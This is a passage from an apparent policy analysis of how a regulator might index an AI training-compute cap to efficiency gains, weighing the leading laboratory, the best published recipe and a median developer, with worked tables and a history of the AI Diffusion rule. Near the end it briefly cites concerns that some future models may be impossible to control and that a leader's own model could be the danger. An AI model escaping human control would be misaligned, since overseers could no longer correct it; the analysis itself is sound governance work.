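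E_i × K ÷ (E_i^w × the other developers' part of the index)

If developer i becomes 10 per cent more efficient, the numerator rises by a factor of 1.1 and the denominator by 1.1^w, so the developer's permitted effective compute rises by a factor of 1.1^(1−w). If the developer hides the improvement, the index doesn't change and its effective compute rises by the full 10 per cent. The same formula holds under the growth rule.

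| Weight in the index | Gain if the regulator measures the improvement | Gain if the developer hides it | Effect of a measured improvement on every other developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 10% | −0.9% |
| 1/3 | 6.6% | 10% | −3.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.9% | 10% | −6.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | −9.1% |

A laboratory that is the sole reference gains no permitted capability from a measured improvement, though it can save money by training its most capable lawful model with 9 per cent fewer operations. The improvement also lowers its rivals' permitted capability by 9.1 per cent. A laboratory that wants the most capable model it can build should therefore conceal the improvement. One that cared only about its lead would be indifferent, because its advantage over each rival grows by 10 per cent whether it discloses the improvement or conceals it.

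Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. In planned economies, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher target the next year, so managers held back output. Martin Weitzman modelled their incentives in 1980. In a simple version, a factory earns $1 for each unit above its target, and the planner raises the next target by half of any excess. One extra unit earns $1 this year but reduces the bonus by 50 cents next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, those losses are worth 83 cents today, so the extra unit is worth only 17 cents.

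The comparison is imperfect because a planner wants more output, while a regulator who caps capability may be happy to see efficiency grow slowly. The MIRI draft even restricts research into better methods. Losing the incentive to improve may therefore do little harm, or even some good, for the regulator. The main danger is concealment, and a 1985 paper by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole offers a closer parallel. In it, a planner does not know how productive a firm is and cannot promise to ignore what it learns, so an efficient firm has a reason to imitate an inefficient one to avoid harder terms later.

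A planner can reduce the problem by fixing targets for several years, which lets the firm keep its gains for longer. A regulator can do this much less. If the leading laboratory improves fourfold a year, fixing the cap for three years would let it build models with 64 times the initial effective compute by the end of that period.

If the cap tracks the highest measured efficiency, the leading laboratory can raise it by hiding methods, but only until someone else's efficiency is the highest measured. In the example, if the laboratory hid all its private methods after two years and no other developer had a secret method better than the best published recipe, the index would track that recipe instead. The cap would rise from 1.6 × 10^22 to 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and the laboratory could reach 2.6 times the ceiling.

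A laboratory could conceal progress without lying, by postponing the final tests of a promising method until after the yearly assessment or by choosing a more modest estimate when several are defensible. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much room there can be for judgement. Brinsa writes that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of this suggests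 deliberate concealment, but it does suggest that a cap which depended on such figures would need an assessor who could see the private version.

### How a published cap can reveal a secret

Developers have to know the cap to obey it. If the leading laboratory is the sole reference and the ceiling, K, is public, anyone can calculate the laboratory's efficiency by dividing K by the cap. If the regulator publishes only the cap, its yearly fall still shows how fast the laboratory is improving. A drop from 2.5 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in two years would reveal a 16-fold gain, and every rival could infer from a sudden sevenfold drop that someone had made a discovery as important as the transformer.

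The cap would not show how the method works, but a rival that knew such a large gain was possible could move researchers and compute into looking for it. Investors or foreign intelligence services might also take an interest. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, sees a drawback in even a more general disclosure. When he published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", although he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

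Within two days of the figures appearing, outsiders had fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The losses alone also don't separate better methods from more compute, but a cap based on one laboratory's efficiency would let readers tell the two apart.

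Averaging several laboratories' efficiencies hides each one's figure less well than it seems to. If an index covers two developers and its weights are known, each can use its own efficiency to calculate the other's. With five or six developers, a rival would need to guess more of the figures, but it might already know most of them fairly well.

The regulator could round the cap, for instance by halving it whenever efficiency has doubled. Someone who sees the cap fall fourfold in a year then knows only that efficiency grew between twofold and eightfold. Rounding hides the growth rate much less over longer periods. If the cap falls 1,024-fold in five years, efficiency grew by an average of between about 3.5-fold and 4.6-fold a year. Rounding also means that the published cap is always somewhat too strict or too loose, and that a laboratory just short of the next step has an especially strong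 reason to hide a small gain.

Delay protects recent discoveries better. The regulator could base this year's cap on last year's measurement, so that rivals learn only about methods the laboratory had a year ago. The leading laboratory could then reach g^d times the ceiling, where g is its yearly efficiency growth and d is the delay in years. With fourfold growth, it could reach four times the ceiling under a one-year delay and twice the ceiling under a six-month delay. The regulator could lower the cap in advance by the growth it expects, but an unexpected discovery that raised efficiency a further sevenfold would let the laboratory reach seven times the ceiling until the delay ended.

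The delay also has to be long enough for the secret to lose its value. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the example, the best published recipe starts half a year behind the leading laboratory. A six-month delay would therefore give the leading laboratory an official efficiency of 2 at the start, the same as the published recipe. Rivals would learn little, but the regulator would have measured private methods to set a cap that it could have calculated from public documents.

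Confidential assessors can examine code, data and matched runs without passing the methods to competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The three measurements it proposes are the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, so training efficiency would have to be added. But however careful the assessors are, the cap still reveals the efficiency they measured.

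To prevent that, the regulator could keep the cap secret and tell developers only whether a proposed run was lawful. But developers could work out the cap by asking about runs of different sizes. If they knew it lay between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, four well-chosen questions would narrow that range to a factor of about 1.3. The regulator could slow this down by accepting applications only for runs that a developer was ready to start. Developers would then have to buy chips and hire staff without knowing what they could lawfully train, which would be a heavy burden on companies that have no secrets to protect.

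Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. METR said the redactions left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR was publishing an opinion, but an official assessor's figure could stop another developer from training a model. Even if two teams measured the same laboratory separately and a court reviewed the evidence in private, that developer would still have to accept a limit whose basis it could not examine.

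## Indexing to the best published training recipe

A regulator that tracks public methods does not need access to any company's secrets. Under the level rule, the cap would be the ceiling K divided by the efficiency of the best published recipe. Anyone with enough chips could check that efficiency if the recipe's developers had released enough for others to repeat it.

### What counts as published

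Some developers describe a technique in a paper. Others release a finished model's weights (the parameters set in training) for anyone to download. A few also release the code and training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models.

A regulator can measure a recipe's efficiency directly only if its code and data are both public. The regulator can then make the same matched runs it would need to test a private method, without asking anyone for access.

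A regulator can use released weights to test what a model can do and count its parameters, but has to trust the developer about how many tokens it was trained on. For example, Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had used 30 trillion, the model would be half as efficient as it looks, and an index based on the reported figure would set the cap at half the right level. Epoch AI lists no training compute at all for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5, two Chinese models from 2026, although anyone can download both.

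If a technique is available only as a written description, the regulator's engineers have to implement it, choose the settings and find the data. If the result is poor, the technique may be weak or the engineers may have tuned it badly.

### What the public record contains

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Meta and DeepSeek released the models' weights and detailed technical reports, but not their training data. Barnett traced each innovation to an original paper and estimated how much compute that paper's experiments used.

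Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute. The estimates for the other 27 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. A regulator with a large cluster could therefore repeat the published experiments. (The total leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale.) But repeating them would not reproduce either model, as the breakdown suggests:

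| Category | Innovations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Splitting a model's layers between chips |
| Model architecture | 8 | The transformer |
| Cheaper computation | 7 | Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers |
| Training process | 6 | Predicting several tokens at once |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing duplicate lines |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla |

Thirteen of the 36 do the same mathematics more practically, for example by using memory better. They save time and money but don't generally give a developer more capability per operation, so an index for a cap counted in operations should mostly exclude them.

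Only four of the catalogue's entries concern data and tokenization, and two of those are ways of splitting text into tokens. In Patel and Han's experiments, however, better data raised efficiency about three times as much as better models did. Public information is therefore scarcest in an area that seems to account for much of the gain. The catalogue also excludes post-training and anything that closed companies have not published.

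Published methods would probably keep improving under a cap. Two thirds of the innovations Barnett studied each took less than 10^22 FLOP to develop, which is the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft, and none took as much as 10^24. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute researchers use for these experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap could restrict later research more.

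### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long open models take to reach the same capability. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The delay was six months if an open model had to score higher than the closed one, rather than just close enough that the difference might be chance. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average delay was three months.

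Later results, mostly on narrower skills, show somewhat longer delays. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the delay in hacking ability in July 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, and the delay on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs at about seven months in September.

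The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

### Why a capability lag is not an efficiency lag

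A model can be more capable because its developer has better methods or because it used more compute. Suppose the effective compute of the best closed models grows by a factor of G each year, open models reach the same level L years later, and the closed developer uses k times as much training compute. Then:

closed developer's efficiency ÷ open developer's efficiency = G^L ÷ k

If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, G is 12. The last three columns of the table show the efficiency ratio for different values of k.

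| Capability lag | Gap in effective compute | Equal compute | Closed developer uses 3 times as much | Closed developer uses 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 7 months | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 10 months | 7.9 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 0.79 |

A ratio below 1 means the open developer is more efficient, even though its models are behind. With a tenfold difference in compute, the ratio is below 1 even if the lag is ten months.

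Epoch AI's data include some possible cases. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 and Grok 4, closed models from about six months earlier, score 150 and 147, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25 and Grok 4's at 5.0 × 10^26. On those figures, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5 and less than an eightieth as much as Grok 4.

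The comparison is rough. Epoch AI labels its figures for both closed models speculative, and its figure for Kimi K2.5 would not include the compute used for any larger model whose answers the developer, Moonshot, used for training. Moonshot also had six more months of research to draw on, although if efficiency grows fourfold a year, that would account for only a twofold difference. By January 2026, OpenAI may also have had much better methods than those it used for GPT-5.

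A regulator should therefore look for the published recipe that reaches a fixed score with the least compute, which may not be the one used to train the highest-scoring open model. The running example assumes that the published recipe starts half a year behind the leading laboratory in efficiency, and the capability lags above can neither confirm nor refute that.

### What other developers can copy

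The fairness argument is that every developer can adopt the method that sets the cap. In the running example, a median developer can reach 37 per cent of the ceiling after two years with its own methods, or all of it with the published recipe. If the cap tracked the leading laboratory, those figures would be 14 and 38 per cent. A developer could also challenge a published-recipe index in court, because both sides could read the documents and repeat the runs.

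Adopting a recipe is harder without its data. In Patel and Han's experiments, a recipe cut training compute 15-fold with its data but only 3.7-fold without it. A developer that could copy such a recipe's design but not its data would reach about a quarter of the ceiling. Counting only recipes with public data removes most of this problem, but a dataset that is lawful in one country may infringe copyright in another, and better selection of English text does little for a developer working in Swahili.

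Some recipes also need more hardware than their operation count suggests. DeepSeek-V3 saves operations by using only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, but the chips still have to store all 671 billion. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of more than eight H100s, and training needs several times that much. A university department with sixteen H100s would struggle to use this design at full size. Larger clusters also need engineers who know how to divide the work. PTD-P, one of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

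The burden of indexing to the best published recipe falls on developers that can afford a run near the limit but lack the data or staff to get the expected capability from it.

### What the leading laboratory keeps

The safety objection is that the leading laboratory can still combine its private methods with all the compute the cap allows. In the running example, the most capable model it is allowed to build grows from twice the ceiling on the first day to 3.9 times the ceiling after five years.

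Nobody could work out the size of this excess from public documents, and a private discovery would increase it without changing the index. A regulator could lower the cap to allow for private methods, but it would have to guess the size of the margin unless it measured some of those methods.

A cap based on the best published methods keeps the hundreds of organisations that can use them within the ceiling. The exceptions are the few laboratories with better private methods, which officials might be able to supervise individually. Those laboratories matter most to a regulator who fears a single exceptional model, and less to one who worries about what many organisations can do.

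### Why developers might stop publishing

Publishing a better method lowers the cap for everyone, including the developer that published it. Suppose a developer finds a method 1.3 times as efficient as the best published recipe, and its rivals use that recipe. The table shows how much effective compute each developer may put into a model before and after publication. It assumes that the laboratory in the last row can't use the new method to improve its own.

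| Developer | Before publication | After publication, if the cap stays fixed | After publication, if the cap follows the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the method | 1.3 K | 1.3 K | K |
| Rival that adopts it | K | 1.3 K | K |
| Rival that can't adopt it | K | K | 0.77 K |
| Laboratory with private methods twice as efficient as the old recipe | 2 K | 2 K | 1.5 K |

With a fixed cap, publishing a method helps the rivals that adopt it, and the author loses only its lead. With an indexed cap, nobody may build a more capable model than before. Rivals that adopt the method gain only a cheaper training run, and everyone else, including the author, has to settle for a less capable model. Authors would have a reason to keep the method secret, and many of their rivals would prefer that they did.

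Some researchers and companies would publish even if doing so tightened the cap, because academic careers depend on publishing and companies use papers to attract researchers. A developer that can't afford a run near the cap loses nothing by publishing and may even hold back its larger competitors. But companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue and universities produced seven, so the index would depend heavily on firms whose own training a tighter cap might restrict.

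Suppose secrecy cuts the yearly growth in the best published recipe's efficiency from 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold. After two years, that efficiency is 7 instead of 24.5, and the cap is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4.1 × 10^22. The leading laboratory can then reach nine times the ceiling instead of 2.6 times. Seeing the index slow, the regulator might conclude that progress had slowed too.

Developers could also publish less about each model. If the index counts only recipes published with code and data, a company can release a model's weights without affecting the cap, as long as it withholds the data. This protects open-weight models, which outsiders use for safety research and other work, but it rewards companies for withholding information the regulator needs.

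A regulator could instead wait a year before counting a new recipe, giving its inventor a temporary advantage in return for disclosure, as a patent does. Unlike a patent, the delay would also help everyone else who adopted the recipe. If training efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, anyone using the newest recipe could reach 3.5 times the ceiling.

### The AI Diffusion rule

An American export control once used published methods as a reference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for some trusted destinations. It did not limit training or restrict open-weight models.

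BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one that anyone could download. It therefore exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than "the most efficient 'published' methods" would need to match the best published model on a range of benchmarks. In effect:

licence threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations needed to match the best open model with published methods

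Suppose a company released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the best published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26. The threshold for closed models would rise to 2 × 10^26. A strong enough open model could therefore exempt some closed models from control.

BIS explained the exemption in terms of how powerful the models are, but the regulation itself compares numbers of operations. A closed laboratory twice as efficient as the published methods could use 1.9 × 10^26 operations to match a model that would take 3.8 × 10^26 with those methods, and still qualify for the exemption. BIS knew that such advantages existed. It attributed the lead of closed models partly to greater computing power and partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances".

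To give exporters certainty, BIS also specified that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". If someone later published a way to match the same open model with 10^26 operations, the threshold would stay at 2 × 10^26. The Diffusion rule avoided the incentive for secrecy because a newly published method could never tighten the control. A training cap can't copy this feature, because it has to fall as published methods improve in order to keep up with efficiency.

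The rule was more useful as an example of how to handle distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count its training as well. For example, if a student model was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on unpublished data from a teacher with unpublished weights, and the teacher's training took 9 × 10^25, the student's total would pass 10^26. If the teacher's weights were published, its training would not count, and the total would probably stay well below 10^26.

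BIS left the question of which closed models qualified for the exemption to later guidance and to technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The rule does not specify whether a published "method" must include its data. At first the answer would not have mattered, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A year later Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models, was still trained with far fewer.

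On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter had to apply the published-methods test. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS had sent a regulation that was expected to rescind parts of the rule for White House review in February, but withdrew the regulation in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

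Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reported on 2 December that BIS had formally repealed the rule and exempted American companies from controls in five countries. The repeal was probably part of a regulation on chip exports that took effect on 19 November, because that regulation contains the same exemption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

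## Indexing to typical practice

A regulator could also base the cap on the efficiency that ordinary developers achieve, even if they could copy better methods. Typical practice is the median efficiency of a set, and the regulator can't calculate it without first deciding what belongs in the set.

### The median model, developer and FLOP

Suppose seven developers use publicly available methods. The most efficient, P, uses the best published recipe and has an efficiency of 2, as in the running example. The leading laboratory has an efficiency of 4, but it is not one of the seven because its methods are private. For simplicity, assume that all of a developer's models are equally efficient.

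| Developer | Training efficiency | Models released this year | Training compute this year (10^22 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Q | 1.6 | 2 | 50 |
| R | 1.3 | 3 | 30 |
| S | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| T | 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| U | 0.5 | 14 | 6 |
| V | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |

The median developer is S, with three developers above it and three below. The median model is one of U's, because U released 14 of the 35 models. The median FLOP is the middle one of all the operations, ranked by the efficiency of the method that used them. P accounts for the first 40 per cent and Q for the next 25, so it belongs to Q. (This is the median's version of weighting developers by compute.)

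Under the level rule, with a ceiling K of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, these choices give caps that differ by a factor of 3.2:

| Reading of "the median" | Efficiency index | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute open to the leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median FLOP | 1.6 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 K |
| Median developer | 1 | 10^24 | 4 K |
| Median model | 0.5 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 K |

Adding the leading laboratory to the set would raise the median developer's efficiency only slightly, to 1.15. But if the laboratory used more compute than the other seven developers combined, the median FLOP would belong to the laboratory, and "typical practice" would mean an efficiency of 4.

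The growth rule depends just as much on which models are counted. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found is for all 809 of their models. Their regression on the 122 models from major developers implies a 2.2-fold gain, which could be statistical noise, and for the larger half of those models it implies a gain of about 51-fold. Dividing a cap of 10^24 FLOP by these gains gives 1.3 × 10^23, 4.5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively. The gains are averages, not medians, but a regulator computing a median would also have to choose a sample.

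A regulator needs a rule for counting models, because developers often make new ones by training an existing base model a little further. Mertens and colleagues report that 211 base models underlie 770 models on the public leaderboard they used. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. If a regulator counted every variant, the base models that people modify most often would get the most weight.

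The median FLOP is the hardest to find because it depends on how much computing power each developer spends on training. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) often estimates the largest developers' computing power from their electricity capacity or spending. Those totals also include computing power used for research and for answering users' questions, so a regulator would still have to work out how much went into training.

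The median developer fits the purpose best, since a cap restricts developers, and the rest of this section uses it.

### How far public data go

Calculating the median takes less information than an average, because the regulator needs accurate figures only for developers near the middle. If it knows that P is well above S and V is well below, it doesn't need the exact efficiencies of P and V. It also doesn't need access to private methods, because the set includes only public ones.

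Still, indexing to typical practice requires training compute and test scores for enough developers, and the public record has gaps. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, but training compute was known for only 44. Developers that publish their compute may differ from those that don't, so a median based only on those that do could be misleading.

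Filling the gaps with estimates can make the calculation circular. For some models without published details, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between the two. This is a reasonable way to guess a model's size, but a regulator who used the result to calculate efficiency would get back the efficiency that Epoch AI had assumed.

In Epoch AI's own check, its method put DeepSeek-V2's training compute at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 10^24. Using the estimate would make the model look ordinary, even though it needed less than a quarter of the expected compute. A regulator should leave out models whose compute is known only from such estimates, or at most use other evidence to place them above or below the median.

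### False reports and hidden improvements

One extreme figure has little effect on a median. If P reported an efficiency of 200 instead of 2, the median would still be 1. The geometric mean of the seven figures would almost double, and an index based on the highest figure would rise a hundredfold.

A developer can move the median by falsely reporting an efficiency on the other side of it, but only as far as the next developer's figure. If P claimed an efficiency of 0.3, the median would fall to 0.8 and the cap would rise by a quarter. If V claimed 5, the median would rise to 1.3.

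This protection is much weaker when several reports are wrong in the same direction. Developers that want to train larger models all benefit from a looser cap, which gives them a reason to understate their efficiency. If P, Q and R each claimed 0.3, the median would fall to 0.4 and the cap would rise to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A test that misjudges every developer's models in the same way would also shift the median, even if everyone were honest.

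Indexing the cap to the median reduces the incentive to hide improvements. If P becomes 10 per cent more efficient, the median doesn't change, so P can put 10 per cent more effective compute into its best model whether or not the regulator knows. Publishing a method lowers the cap only once enough developers have adopted it to raise the median.

Ordinary developers also avoid the losses that the other two indices can impose, because the median developer can always reach K. But this guarantee applies to whichever company is at the median at the time, so if S improves more slowly than its neighbours, it drops below the median and its permitted effective compute shrinks.

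### Newcomers can loosen the cap

A median can also fall because the population changes. The transparency index's 2025 edition, for example, added new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so some of the fall in its average may reflect these changes rather than greater secrecy.

Suppose four small developers with efficiencies of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 join the original seven. The median efficiency is now 0.5, that of U, which ranks sixth of the eleven. The cap doubles to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the leading laboratory can reach 8 K instead of 4 K, although nobody's methods have become worse.

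Newcomers can also hide real progress. If the original seven all double their efficiency in the year the four arrive, U rises to 1 and becomes the median developer. The index is still 1, so the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, and each of the seven can put twice as much effective compute into a model as before.

Something like this could well happen. Epoch AI finds that a few models are trained with close to the most compute and many with far less. In its central projection, the yearly number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year, but the number using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11 per cent. This trend would pull the median down if smaller developers are less efficient. The evidence on whether they are is mixed, and efficient newcomers would push the median up.

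A minimum size for inclusion would keep out the smallest developers. Suppose each of the four newcomers uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP a year. With the original efficiencies, the results are:

| Minimum training compute per year | Developers included | Median efficiency | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 | 1 | 10^24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 | 1.45 | 6.9 × 10^23 |

The lower minimum solves the problem in this case. The higher one also removes T, U and V, which tightens the cap by almost a third. Developers will argue over the minimum because it helps determine how strict the law is.

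The choice of source can set an unstated minimum for which models count. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its definition of "notable", which covers models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically important or the best at some task. A median taken from the notable models would leave out more than half of the total, and the omitted models are probably not a random sample.

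A low minimum is also cheap to meet. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a think tank report on trends in training costs, puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $155 million in 2024, falling to $30 million by 2029 as chips improve. At the same prices per FLOP, 10^22 FLOP would cost about $15,000 in 2024 and $3,000 in 2029. For around $60,000, a company could double the cap by setting up four firms that deliberately use outdated methods. To prevent this, the regulator would need to count affiliated firms as one developer and check that small firms were really trying to build good models.

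Alternatively, the regulator could compare only developers that appear in both years, much as BLS links new shops into its price index. If the original seven double their efficiency, this method gives the correct growth factor of 2 no matter who else enters the market. But it has its own bias, because developers that go out of business drop out of the comparison. If the least efficient developers are the most likely to fail, the method will overstate typical progress.

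### Wider access and higher performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown separate two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model, so the largest investors can reach levels nobody has reached.

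Pilz, Heim and Brown measure efficiency per dollar, which improves with both better methods and cheaper chips. A training cap limits operations, so cheaper chips don't change what a developer may lawfully train, but they let more developers afford a training run as large as the cap allows.

A cap indexed to typical practice therefore limits the access effect only above the ceiling. The median developer can't go past K with its usual methods, but the cap doesn't stop poorer developers from catching up to K as training costs fall. CNAS estimates that a model equivalent to a 10^26 FLOP run of 2024 would cost about $10 million to train by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

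How much the cap limits the performance effect depends on whether the leading laboratory improves faster than the median. The next table uses the running example's annual growth rates: fourfold for the leading laboratory, 3.5-fold for the best published recipe and threefold for typical practice.

| Cap and developer | At the start | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap: leading laboratory | 4 K | 64 K | 4,096 K |
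| Fixed cap: median developer | K | 9 K | 243 K |
| Indexed cap: leading laboratory | 4 K | 7.1 K | 17 K |
| Indexed cap: user of the best published recipe | 2 K | 2.7 K | 4.3 K |
| Indexed cap: median developer | K | K | K |

The indexed cap removes most of the leading laboratory's growth because the median matches most of its improvement. In their basic model, Pilz, Heim and Brown assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, in which case the laboratory would stay at 4 K indefinitely. They then relax this assumption because large companies can hire top researchers and have become less willing to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The cap does not offset the leader's gains beyond the median.

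As the row for the best published recipe shows, any developer with the necessary data and staff can exceed the ceiling without secret methods by adopting that recipe. If most developers did so, median efficiency would rise and the cap would fall, but only after the regulator had measured the change.

### When typical developers are the right population

The case for typical practice is strongest when the danger depends on how many people can build a capable model. Suppose it is tolerable for one company to have a model that can find security flaws, but not for hundreds of companies to have one. The efficiency of ordinary developers then largely determines when the danger arrives. CNAS suggests that if 10^26 FLOP models prove dangerous, the reporting threshold may have to fall as methods improve. For this kind of danger, the rate at which ordinary developers' methods improve is a sensible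 guide to how fast the threshold should fall.

But the median is a lax standard, because almost half the set is above it. In the seven-developer example, P, Q and R can all exceed the ceiling on the first day. In a set of 300 developers, about 150 could. A regulator who wanted only a few developers above K would need a much higher percentile, such as the 95th, and would lose some of the median's resistance to false reports.

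Indexing to typical practice works better for reporting thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler write that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it keeps catching the same capability, but that they also let startups and academics reach that capability, and a lower threshold would burden many of them. Indexing the threshold to the leading laboratory would increase that burden. After two years in the running example, the median developer would have to report models with only 14 per cent of the effective compute that concerned the regulator.

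The extra paperwork could be considerable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts about 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and about 165 above 10^25, so lowering the threshold tenfold roughly doubles the number of models above it. If the same pattern held, the sevenfold difference between an index based on the leading laboratory and one based on typical practice would add about 80 per cent to that number.

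A threshold based on typical practice can still miss the most advanced model. Suppose the European threshold followed typical practice, and the leading laboratory, four times as efficient as a typical developer, trained that model with compute C. A typical developer would need 4C to train an equivalent, so a threshold of 4C would cover the equivalent but not the original. The European Commission could still designate the original separately, which is practical because there are only a few leading laboratories to watch.

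A prohibition has no such remedy unless the law adds one. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, the developers a median-indexed cap restrains least. In the example, after five years the leading laboratory could lawfully build a model with 17 times the ceiling's effective compute.

Letting the leading laboratory pull ahead could help with defence against dangerous capabilities. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a "critical period" between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and the point at which many others can reproduce it. During that time the leader can warn governments and use its stronger model to build defences, for instance by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The cap could lengthen this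 period by holding typical developers at K. But Heim and Pilz warn that defence may be very difficult in biotechnology even with a better model, and that some future models may be impossible to control. A longer lead also doesn't help if the leader's own model is the danger, as Scher and colleagues fear.

A regulator could keep the median index and lower the ceiling until the cap also constrained the leading laboratory. The ceiling would have to be K ÷ 4 at the start, K ÷ 7.1 after two years and K ÷ 17 after five. To find those divisors, the regulator would have to measure the laboratory's private methods every year, and the resulting cap would be the same as one indexed directly to the laboratory.

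## Rules that combine or avoid a single reference group

A regulator can avoid relying on just one of the three reference groups and accepting its faults. Laws on pollution and household appliances base their standards on the best performers, often without depending on a single firm, and a training cap could use a similar approach. The regulator could also give each developer its own cap, or try to stop methods from improving so that the cap doesn't need to be adjusted for efficiency gains.

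### Averaging the best performers

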